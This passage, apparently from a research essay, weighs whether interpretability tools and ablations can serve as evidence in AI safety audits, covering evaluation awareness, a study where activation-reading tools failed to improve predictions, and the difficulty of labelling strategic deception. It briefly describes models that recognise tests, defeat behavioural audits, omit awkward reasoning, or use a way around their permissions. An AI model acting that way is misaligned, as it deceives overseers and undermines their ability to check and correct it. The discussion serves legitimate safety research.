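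For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. An intervention with suitable controls could provide that estimate, which cannot be obtained by scoring how often the awareness appears.

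### Is internal evidence ready for this use?

The most direct test of activation reading so far had a negative result. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and investigates its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the proposed cause of a model's coding error was misleading parameter names. Renaming the parameters and sampling 30 new responses shows whether the error becomes less frequent.

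These experiments provided questions with known answers. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five requests to one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Agents with a tool predicted no better than agents without one. This held for two target models and for agents from three model families.

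The agents did use the tools. In the coding example, the natural language autoencoder indicated what the model took the function to do, which helped the agent predict the effect of the new names. In other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent. The tools' output usually described both the supposed cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never described one as leading to the other.

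Karvonen and colleagues give reasons not to generalise too far. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and a model may represent a complicated deception more clearly than a small error. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed rather than what it would have done with a different prompt. But claims about belief tend to imply a prediction about what the model would have done if it had believed something else. If developers write in a system card that a model regarded a way around its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have used it had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive, and that auditors should ideally test them by changing the prompt or the activations.

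The CHIVE result therefore counts against treating activations as evidence of cause, but not directly against ablation, which none of the three tools performed. If anything, it makes interventions more important. It also suggests a fair test of interventions, in which one group of predictors gets the transcript, another gets the transcript plus ablation results, and the two groups are compared on how well they predict the results of new experiments.

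Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet establish how reliable a detector of strategic deception is, because researchers have too few examples they can confidently label. A model that gives wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be following a learned reflex rather than trying to mislead her. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt meant to induce a lie may change what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere. Training a model to deceive does not solve this problem, because its motives are as hard to determine as any other model's.

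The same problem affects a circuit that an auditor labels "deception". An ablation may show convincingly that the circuit controls false statements in the test examples. If those statements come from reflex or role play, the result may not apply to a model that deceives strategically.

The argument for internal evidence is that the alternatives also have weaknesses. A model that recognises tests can defeat an audit based only on behaviour, and its written reasoning may omit whatever would be awkward to state. Despite their results, Karvonen and colleagues still think activation-reading tools can be valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. Even a noisy tool can be useful if its output mentions concealment unprompted, because that gives an auditor something specific to investigate.

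The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a safety case can use evidence for different purposes. Internal evidence is good enough to raise a doubt, since a false alarm takes only time to investigate, but it is much weaker as a reason to dismiss one, since the tool may have missed the problem. If a safety case relies on an ablation to remove a doubt, the auditor needs joint removals and controls that match the claim, and should also have independent tests of the whole system that reach the same conclusion.

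### How far the evidence is from the models under audit

The best-studied circuits come from GPT-2 small, and published measurements of self-repair only cover models with up to 12 billion parameters. Anthropic's risk reports and system cards cover very different models.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing these models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. They are much more capable than GPT-2 small, which sometimes fails to finish a sentence about Mary and John.

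The tasks in ablation studies differ from those in audits as much as the models do. Most ablation studies score one word or a short answer, while an audited agent may work for hours, use tools and read what it has written earlier. This gives the agent another way to recover from an ablation. If a removed head would have supplied a fact at one step, the agent may find that fact in its notes or look it up again at the next. Measurements of self-repair on single words do not include this kind of recovery, so an auditor cannot use them to determine how much of a lost ability an agent would regain over a long task.

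Auditors also need access to a model's internals. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and ablate every head, but an outside auditor can do this to a closed model only if its developer provides access. An outside team could run the GLM-5 experiment because the model's weights are public. Of these experiments, it tested the kind of behaviour closest to what a current audit tests, but its controls left the main result without a clear interpretation.
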